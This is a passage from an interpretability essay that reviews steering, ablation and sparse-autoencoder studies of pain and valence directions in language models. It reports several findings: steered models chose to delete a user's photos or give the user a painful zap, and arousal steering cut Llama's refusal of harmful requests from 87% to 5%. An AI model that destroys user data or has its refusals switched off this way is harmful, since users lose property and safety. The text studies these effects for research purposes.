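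Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models in the pain search, is about 200 to 250, whereas most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. This difference may have contributed to the null result. The estimate isn't precise, though, and they recommend their method more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. An L0 that suits some features can be too high or too low for others. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) got the cleanest features for a word's first letter at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. A comparison of patients should therefore use several SAEs with different settings.

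### "Hurt dog" and "hurt child"

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A feature for "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". The model can still have a single representation of the letter. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one stood for new concepts.

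Large SAEs also combine concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A large SAE might learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and represent the blue square with just one.

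The same could happen to "hurt" and "dog". Suppose a model represents them as perpendicular unit vectors H and D, so that the activation for a hurt dog is H + D. Two separate features reconstruct it with a total activation of 2, which adds 2λ to the penalty. A single "hurt dog" feature along (H + D)/√2 reconstructs it with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, training will favour the combined feature, and also a "hurt child" feature along (H + C)/√2, where C is the vector for "child". Both features would result from the penalty and the size of the dictionary, even though the model has one direction for harm.

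A sparse autoencoder can learn a broad harm feature that still fails to activate for some patients. Chanin and colleagues found a similar failure, which they call absorption, in a feature that was active on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for starting with "s", about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much. When they removed the starting-with-"s" direction from the "short" feature, the feature no longer had a significant effect on how the model identified the word's first letter. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. By analogy, a general pain feature could be inactive on text about hurt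 pigs because a "hurt pig" feature has absorbed its role.

A sparse autoencoder can learn separate features for hurt dogs and hurt children even if the model has a shared harm direction. It can also learn one feature for both when the model has no shared direction, since a dictionary that is too small can merge concepts that tend to occur together.

Leask and colleagues test whether a feature from a large SAE is new or only a recombination by inserting it into a smaller SAE. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. A "hurt dog" feature that only combines "hurt" and "dog" should make the reconstruction worse.

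Another solution is to add up the features instead of counting how many the patients share. For each patient category p, one computes

Σ [mean f_i(p, harmed) − mean f_i(p, unharmed)] w_i

which is the harm direction d(p) as the SAE rebuilds it. In the example, the hurt dog activates only the "hurt dog" feature, which rebuilds H + D, and the unhurt dog activates only a "dog" feature, which rebuilds D. The difference is H, and for the child it is also H. The dog and the child share no features at all, yet their harm directions have a cosine of 1.

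## What steering and ablation show

Berg and Kaiser found that a model can represent good and bad states without acting on them. They built their valence direction separately from the base and finished chat versions of the open model OLMo 2 32B. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.995, so a probe would hardly have distinguished the models. But when they used steering to attach a good or bad state to one of two options, the chat model's later choice followed the state, while the base model's hardly changed. The representation already existed after pretraining, and later training connected it to choice. This happened mostly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one.

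The causal test proposed earlier is to add the nurse direction while the model reads about an unhurt pig, chatbot or dragon, or remove it while the model reads about a hurt one, and then ask the model how the patient is. None of the steering studies below includes this test. The closest are two experiments, one varying who has a pleasant or unpleasant experience and the other varying who would lose something through the model's choice.

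### A state hidden behind the same words

In each of Berg and Kaiser's sessions, the model visits two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It goes to each zone six times and writes a few sentences about its experience there. Steering is on during visits to one zone and off during visits to the other. It is also off at the end, when the model has to choose a zone to continue in.

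In this version, the model could base its choice on its own descriptions. For example, OLMo wrote under negative steering that the silence in Zone N1 was "so heavy it feels like it's crushing my chest". Berg and Kaiser therefore ran a second version with fixed text. The model first wrote all 12 passages without steering, then read the same transcript again with steering on only at the tokens about one zone. As a transformer reads, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, and attention uses them when processing later tokens. Steering can affect the choice only through this cache, because the words are identical and steering is off when the model chooses.

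The outcome is the choice margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The steering effect was the margin with steering minus the margin for the same transcript without it. In one example, positive steering raised the margin for Zone W6 from 1.78 to 3.53. The model picked W6 both times, so counting answers would have missed the effect.

In OLMo, the margin rose with the dose, and random directions of the same length had much smaller effects. Berg and Kaiser found a robust effect in five of the seven models they tested, all except Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. When they also asked which zone to avoid and combined the two questions, valence had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. In Qwen3 32B, however, the effect came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma it shrank at the largest doses. Gemma also tended to avoid a steered zone whether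 the steering was positive or negative.

In the five models, steering along directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow had smaller effects than steering along the valence direction. Most models could still repeat the passages word for word, so the steering hadn't simply changed what they remembered about each zone.

### Maya's visits and Sam's choice

Berg and Kaiser then rewrote the fixed transcripts so that a person called Maya, rather than the model, visits the zones. They steered only the passages about the visits and again asked the model to choose for itself. The table gives the effect of steering Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own, so 1 means the effect is the same whoever visited.

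| Question to the model | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and leave, combined | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Which zone would it continue in? | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Which zone would it leave? | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Which zone would it choose or avoid being sent to? (combined) | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Continue and leave, combined, with both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | not tested |

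The ratio depends on the wording, but no model consistently favours its own visits when only one visitor appears. When Maya and the model visit the zones in the same conversation, the model's visits affect its own choice somewhat more than Maya's do.

In that shared conversation, the model also had to predict what Maya and a third person, Sam, would choose. Sam had never been to either zone. The model's prediction for Maya depended more on her visits than on its own visits. Its prediction for Sam moved at least as much as its own choice did.

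Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model mainly attaches the state's value to the zone and can then apply it to anyone who has to choose. They compare this to experiments in which animals come to prefer a place where they were in a good state. But Sam knows nothing about the zones, so a model that kept track of who knows what should expect him to pick at random. The model doesn't, which Berg and Kaiser suggest may be a failure of theory of mind. The model may also have answered for itself, in which case its prediction for Sam is not evidence of whose state the direction represents.

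The Maya experiment matters here because one direction had about the same effect in passages about an AI system as in passages about a human. But the AI is an unusual patient. In one fixed transcript, it notices a scent of lavender and freshly brewed tea and finds the furniture inviting, so it differs from a human visitor only in name. The model could also choose the better zone without representing Maya as happy or unhappy there.

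Researchers could easily repeat the experiment with a pig, a delivery robot and a parked car visiting the zones. If steering had its full effect during the car's visits, the direction would mark places as good or bad whether or not anybody was there to suffer. One of Berg and Kaiser's checks already suggests this. The effect stayed positive in all seven models when nobody described an experience and the transcript contained only "You are now in" with the zone's name, followed by an empty reply.

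### Distress on neutral prompts

Tagliabue and colleagues first used steering to see what their pain axis makes a model write. They gave all 25 models 50 neutral prompts, about things like putting receipts in a drawer, each ending in "I feel:". They steered the models at increasing strengths with the version of the axis built from natural sentences (S2).

As the coefficient increased, the outputs changed in the same order in every model, although some models broke down at lower strengths than others. Negative coefficients produced a mix of calm and concern. At +0.5 the models wrote of being trapped or suffocating, and at middle strengths they called themselves worthless, unloved and a failure. At +3 most produced repetition or nonsense. Words for the body were almost absent. In most models this was true even with the direction built from the rigid template (S1), which makes words such as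 "burning" more likely when applied directly to the vocabulary.

This shows that the direction can change what a model writes, beyond adding the words the direction promotes. It doesn't show that the direction affects descriptions of other patients, because "I feel:" prompts the model to describe a first-person state. Ending the prompts with "The pig feels:" or "The car feels:" would be a simple way to test that. Some models, especially base models, did switch from "I" to "you" and told the other person they were a liar who deserved nothing. This fits a direction that represents being belittled at least as well as one that represents the model's own pain.

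### Choosing who loses what

The button task comes closer to comparing patients, because it varies who would suffer the loss. Tagliabue and colleagues described the effects of two buttons to a steered model and asked it to press one. In one example, the first button "permanently deletes" the user's poems and photos of their children, and the second flips a switch connected to nothing. They used three sizes of Qwen 2.5, which they had fine-tuned so that the models would not answer every question about their own state with a denial.

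The table shows how often the 32B model's first choice was to delete something. The random, fear and sadness directions had the same length as the pain direction.

| Deletion, and the alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's photos, or nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Another model's weights, or nothing | 0% | 21% | 10% | 44% | 58% |
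| Its own weights, or nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| The user's photos, or turning on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Its own weights, or turning on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| The user's photos, or the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |

The fear direction had little more effect than random directions. The sadness direction had a large effect when the alternative did nothing, but a much smaller one when the alternative was turning on a lamp. When the alternative did nothing, the 72B model deleted the user's photos about as often with the sadness direction (54%) as with the pain direction (51%), so the difference between sadness and pain is less general than the table suggests.

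A later check with 100 new random directions supports the 32B result. On four of these comparisons, pain steering led to the harmful choice in 76% to 94% of trials, compared with 5% to 21% for a typical random direction. At most five of the 100 random directions matched pain on any comparison. The advantage was smaller on five buttons that caused harm but also promised to relieve the model's pain, where pain steering had a larger effect than 78 of the 100 random directions.

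The effect is about as strong when the user suffers the loss as when the model itself does, and somewhat weaker when another model does. This looks like evidence for something shared across patients, although deleting a photo isn't painful in the way a burn is, and the model may not treat the deletion of weights as a harm to anybody. Only one button causes physical pain. It gives the user a "painful zap" and is supposed to bring the model relief. The 32B model chose it 52% of the time under pain steering, 34% under random directions and 1.5% without steering. None of the buttons harms an animal. Adding one button that zaps a pig and another that sends the same current through a parked car would show how much the choice depends on the patient.

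### "Better" and "worse"

A more basic reason not to treat these choices as judgements about the victims is that the steered model often contradicted itself. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the 32B model which of two buttons was better to press and, separately, which was worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. Under pain steering, it chose the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

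Suppose steering changes the log-odds of naming the harmful button in two ways. It adds k whatever the question, and it adds e to the extent that the model now evaluates the harmful outcome more favourably. The change is then

k + e for "Which is better?"

k − e for "Which is worse?"

Half the difference between the two changes is e, and half their sum is k. A model that answers both questions with the harmful button has a large k. We can therefore learn little from its choices about e, which is the quantity that matters for how the model values a user's photos or its own weights.

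Tagliabue and colleagues therefore don't interpret the choices as a preference for harm. They suggest that steering makes the model give less weight to consequences, but because k is large, a simpler explanation remains possible. The model may pick whichever option best fits the injected state, in which case the victim matters only as part of a sad description. For example, a button that destroys something precious fits worthlessness and loss better than a desk lamp does.

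Berg and Kaiser's experiment handles this better. When they asked which zone to avoid instead of which to continue in, the effect of valence changed sign in every model that had shown an effect. A general pull towards the steered zone would have kept the same sign. Their combined measure is half the difference between the two margins, which removes such a pull, as the formula for e does.

### A missing motive and a narrow dose

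An animal in pain often works to make it stop. Tagliabue and colleagues looked for similar behavior in models by comparing a relief button that switched steering off with a sham button that changed nothing. Models pressed the sham button again more often than the relief button. In the 32B model, this gap was 58 percentage points under pain steering and 52 under steering in random directions, so it mostly reflected whether any steering was still on.

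The other results also count against relief-seeking. When the 32B model could choose between free relief from pain and a switch that did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time under pain steering, compared with 81% under random directions and 86% without steering. Adding "relieves your pain but" to the description of the photo-deleting button lowered the button's share of choices from 75% to 55%. An earlier version of the paper had the phrase "act to relieve" harm in its title, but the current title refers only to models acting on it.

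According to Tagliabue and colleagues, an independent replication and extension of the two-button experiment by Allchin, Allchin and Allchin (2026) also found that the choices don't depend on a promise of relief. Two other groups have posted reanalyses of the first version. None of the three has been peer reviewed. They can confirm what happens in this task, but they don't supply the missing comparison between patients.

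Failing to find a motivating effect doesn't prove that the state has none. In some exploratory tests, the model could learn what an unlabelled button did only by detecting a change in its own state. The earlier part of the conversation still carried the effects of steering, so the model might have failed to detect the relief.

The useful range of steering strengths is also narrow. At half the usual coefficient, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At the usual coefficient, the 32B model chose to delete the photos rather than do nothing 95% of the time when the delete button came first, and an implied 55% or so when it came second. At 1.5 times the usual coefficient, the figures were 40% and 71%, respectively. Testing only one order could therefore suggest that stronger steering greatly weakens the effect or strengthens it, depending on the order.

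The 32B model answered factual questions about as well with pain steering (138 of 200 correct) as without it (137). In the 72B model, though, accuracy on simple two-option questions fell from 100% to 76.5%, so its behaviour on the buttons may come partly from a general loss of ability to choose.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to unsteered models. Activation along the pain axis rises in conversations where the user gaslights, insults or dismisses the model, but without added steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 first choices across 140 saved conversations of this kind.

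### Removing the pain direction

To test whether models need the pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues edited each model's weights so that no layer could write to it. They confirmed that activation along it fell to zero at every layer, then gave the models 100 of the conversations that had scored highest on the pain axis.

Ablation hardly changed the replies of 24 of the 25 models. The exception was Gemma 2 2B Instruct, which sometimes mistook the user's hostility for a joke. For example, it answered "You think nothing. You feel nothing" by saying that this was a good one. It made this mistake in 17 of 100 replies after removal of the S2 direction and in 26 after removal of both pain directions, but never after removal of the fear, negative emotion or random direction.

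We can conclude little from the null result for the other models, because their usual replies contain no distress for ablation to remove. These models mostly agree with the user or state that an AI has no feelings, which they can continue to do without a representation of pain. Tagliabue and colleagues make the same point and limit their conclusion to this particular behaviour.

Nobody asked the edited models who was hurt, which the test with the nurse direction would require. That test also needs control questions, such as which pig was standing on the left, to check that the model can still follow the story. If the model got worse at recognising injuries to pigs and to nurses by about the same amount, but kept its score on the control questions, recognising the two kinds of injury would depend on something in common.

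If ablating the direction changed nothing, the categories could still share a representation. The work on dangerous requests described earlier found that new probes could still detect a category after the researchers removed its original direction. A model may have several ways to detect that a pig is hurt, so it can still answer correctly after losing one direction. Removing a larger subspace would reduce this problem but would also remove more unrelated information. Removing a random subspace of the same size is therefore a necessary comparison.

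### Valence for anyone, pain for the one addressed

The results of the two main steering studies seem to conflict on whose states matter. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, valence has about the same effect on the model's choice whether the steered visits are Maya's or the model's. In the other study, the pain axis rises for harm to the one addressed but not for the other speaker's suffering. The papers share an author, Berg, so they are not independent, but they use different directions, designs and token positions.

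Berg and Kaiser added the state to a passage about Maya, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues found the self-other gap by measuring what conversations activate without steering. Berg and Kaiser's result shows that a model can use a state added to such a passage, but not that reading about an unhappy Maya would activate the same direction. Both results could be true of one direction if a model seldom activated it for other people but responded to it in any passage where a researcher added it.

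The token positions also differ. Berg and Kaiser build their direction by averaging activations over whole passages, then steer the tokens about the visits, whereas the gap on the pain axis was measured at the last token before a reply. If the pain axis switches from representing the user's state to the assistant's at that token, as the emotion vectors in Claude did, measuring there could miss a response to the user's pain a few tokens earlier.

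However, the gap nearly disappears when Tagliabue and colleagues measure negative emotion instead of pain. Neither design nor token position can explain this, because the conversations, models and token position are the same and only the direction changes. Berg and Kaiser's valence direction is probably more similar to the negative emotion direction than to the pain direction, because it is computed without subtracting fear, anger and disgust, unlike the pain direction. Neither paper reports a cosine between the valence and pain directions.

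An experiment with a reset tool also suggests that the valence and pain directions differ. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment", which was the steering. The model used it on about 35% of turns under strong negative valence, 21% at half that strength and 7% under random directions. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same model with the pain direction, and the model used the tool on 2% to 5% of turns, compared with 7% to 9% for random directions. The figures come from separate runs, so only the broad contrast is informative.

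The choice of direction is therefore the best-supported explanation, though the subtraction of controls may be what matters, rather than pain itself. Building a pain direction against neutral sentences would help to distinguish these possibilities. One could also add the existing pain direction to Maya's visits and measure the valence direction in the conversations with suffering users. If the directions explain the disagreement, pain steering should have less effect in Maya's visits than in the model's own, and the user's suffering should lower the valence score. If the position explains it, pain steering should work equally well for both visitors.

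The general negative valence direction applies more widely than the pain axis but is less specific. It can carry over from the model to Maya because it marks a place as bad, whether or not a patient is there. The pain axis excludes more of this general badness, but in the existing tests it depends heavily on the patient's role.

Berg and Kaiser built their direction from first-person passages about largely human situations. They suggest building new directions from passages about other people or about situations that only a language model could encounter. Adding passages about animals and testing each direction on every kind of visitor would allow a comparison across patient categories.

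### Controls for a test across patients

Some apparent differences between patients could come from the steering procedure itself. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited steering and other methods in 17 models. With a common procedure that uses unscaled directions, steering seemed to be stronger in larger Qwen3 models. But the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, without a clear relation to model size. After correcting for this and choosing the layer and strength more carefully, they found no significant trend.

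Their correction sets the size of the intervention as a fraction c of the activation's length:

h′ = h + c|h|u

where u is the concept's direction scaled to length 1. This makes doses easier to compare, although Wu and colleagues warn that equal fractions need not have equal effects in different models. The same warning applies to texts about nurses and pigs in one model.

The effect of steering also rose with strength, reached a peak and then fell as the output deteriorated. The best strength for nurses might be past the peak for pigs, and the nurse direction would then seem to transfer poorly for reasons unrelated to harm. The best layer can differ between patients too. A fair comparison would plot the effect against strength for each patient, or choose the layer and strength on some texts from every category and report results on others.

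Wu and colleagues required each direction to pass a check on its meaning. A direction for Paris had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. A similar check for harm could compare a direction for hurt nurses with one for hungry nurses. The first should make "hurt" more likely relative to "hungry" when added to a passage about a healthy, well-fed pig, and the second should do the opposite. If each direction made both words more likely, the two would probably represent general negative valence.

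If steering along a harm direction affected text about pigs less than text about nurses, the difference might not be specific to harm. In Qwen3 8B, Wu and colleagues' steering effect averaged 17.4 units of log-probability for directions representing people and 8.2 for directions representing animals, and none of these directions concern harm. A difference between nurses and pigs could therefore reflect how easily steering changes what a model writes about people and animals in general. Steering along a direction for being asleep or outdoors would help measure this baseline.

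Comparing a steering direction with random ones doesn't rule out every unwanted effect. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted axes for valence and arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is) from three models. Raising arousal in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, and lowering arousal raised its refusal rate on XSTest from 8% to 86%. Steering along nine random directions had no systematic effect.

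Sun and colleagues propose that steering acts directly on the probabilities of words. If so, the model's assessment of the requests need not have changed. Refusals tend to contain "can't" and "sorry", while compliant answers start with words such as "sure", and these two groups of words lie in different regions along the two axes. Similarly, steering along a pain direction could make "suffering" a more likely answer to a question about a pig because the word itself lies along that direction.

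An experimenter can reduce this problem by asking both "Is the pig hurt?" and "Is the pig unhurt?" and halving the difference between the two changes in the log-odds of "yes", which cancels out a bias towards "yes". The arbitrary labels with changing meanings described earlier also help, because a direction for pain has no obvious connection to "violet" or "yellow".

The same intervention should be tested on the car that the branch misses. If the nurse direction makes a model say that the untouched car is in pain, the same answer about the pig should not count as evidence of a shared harm representation. This can easily happen. Steering towards claims of consciousness, for example, led to more mind being attributed to mountains as well as to animals. Questions about the pig's colour and the car's position would check whether the model can still read the passage.
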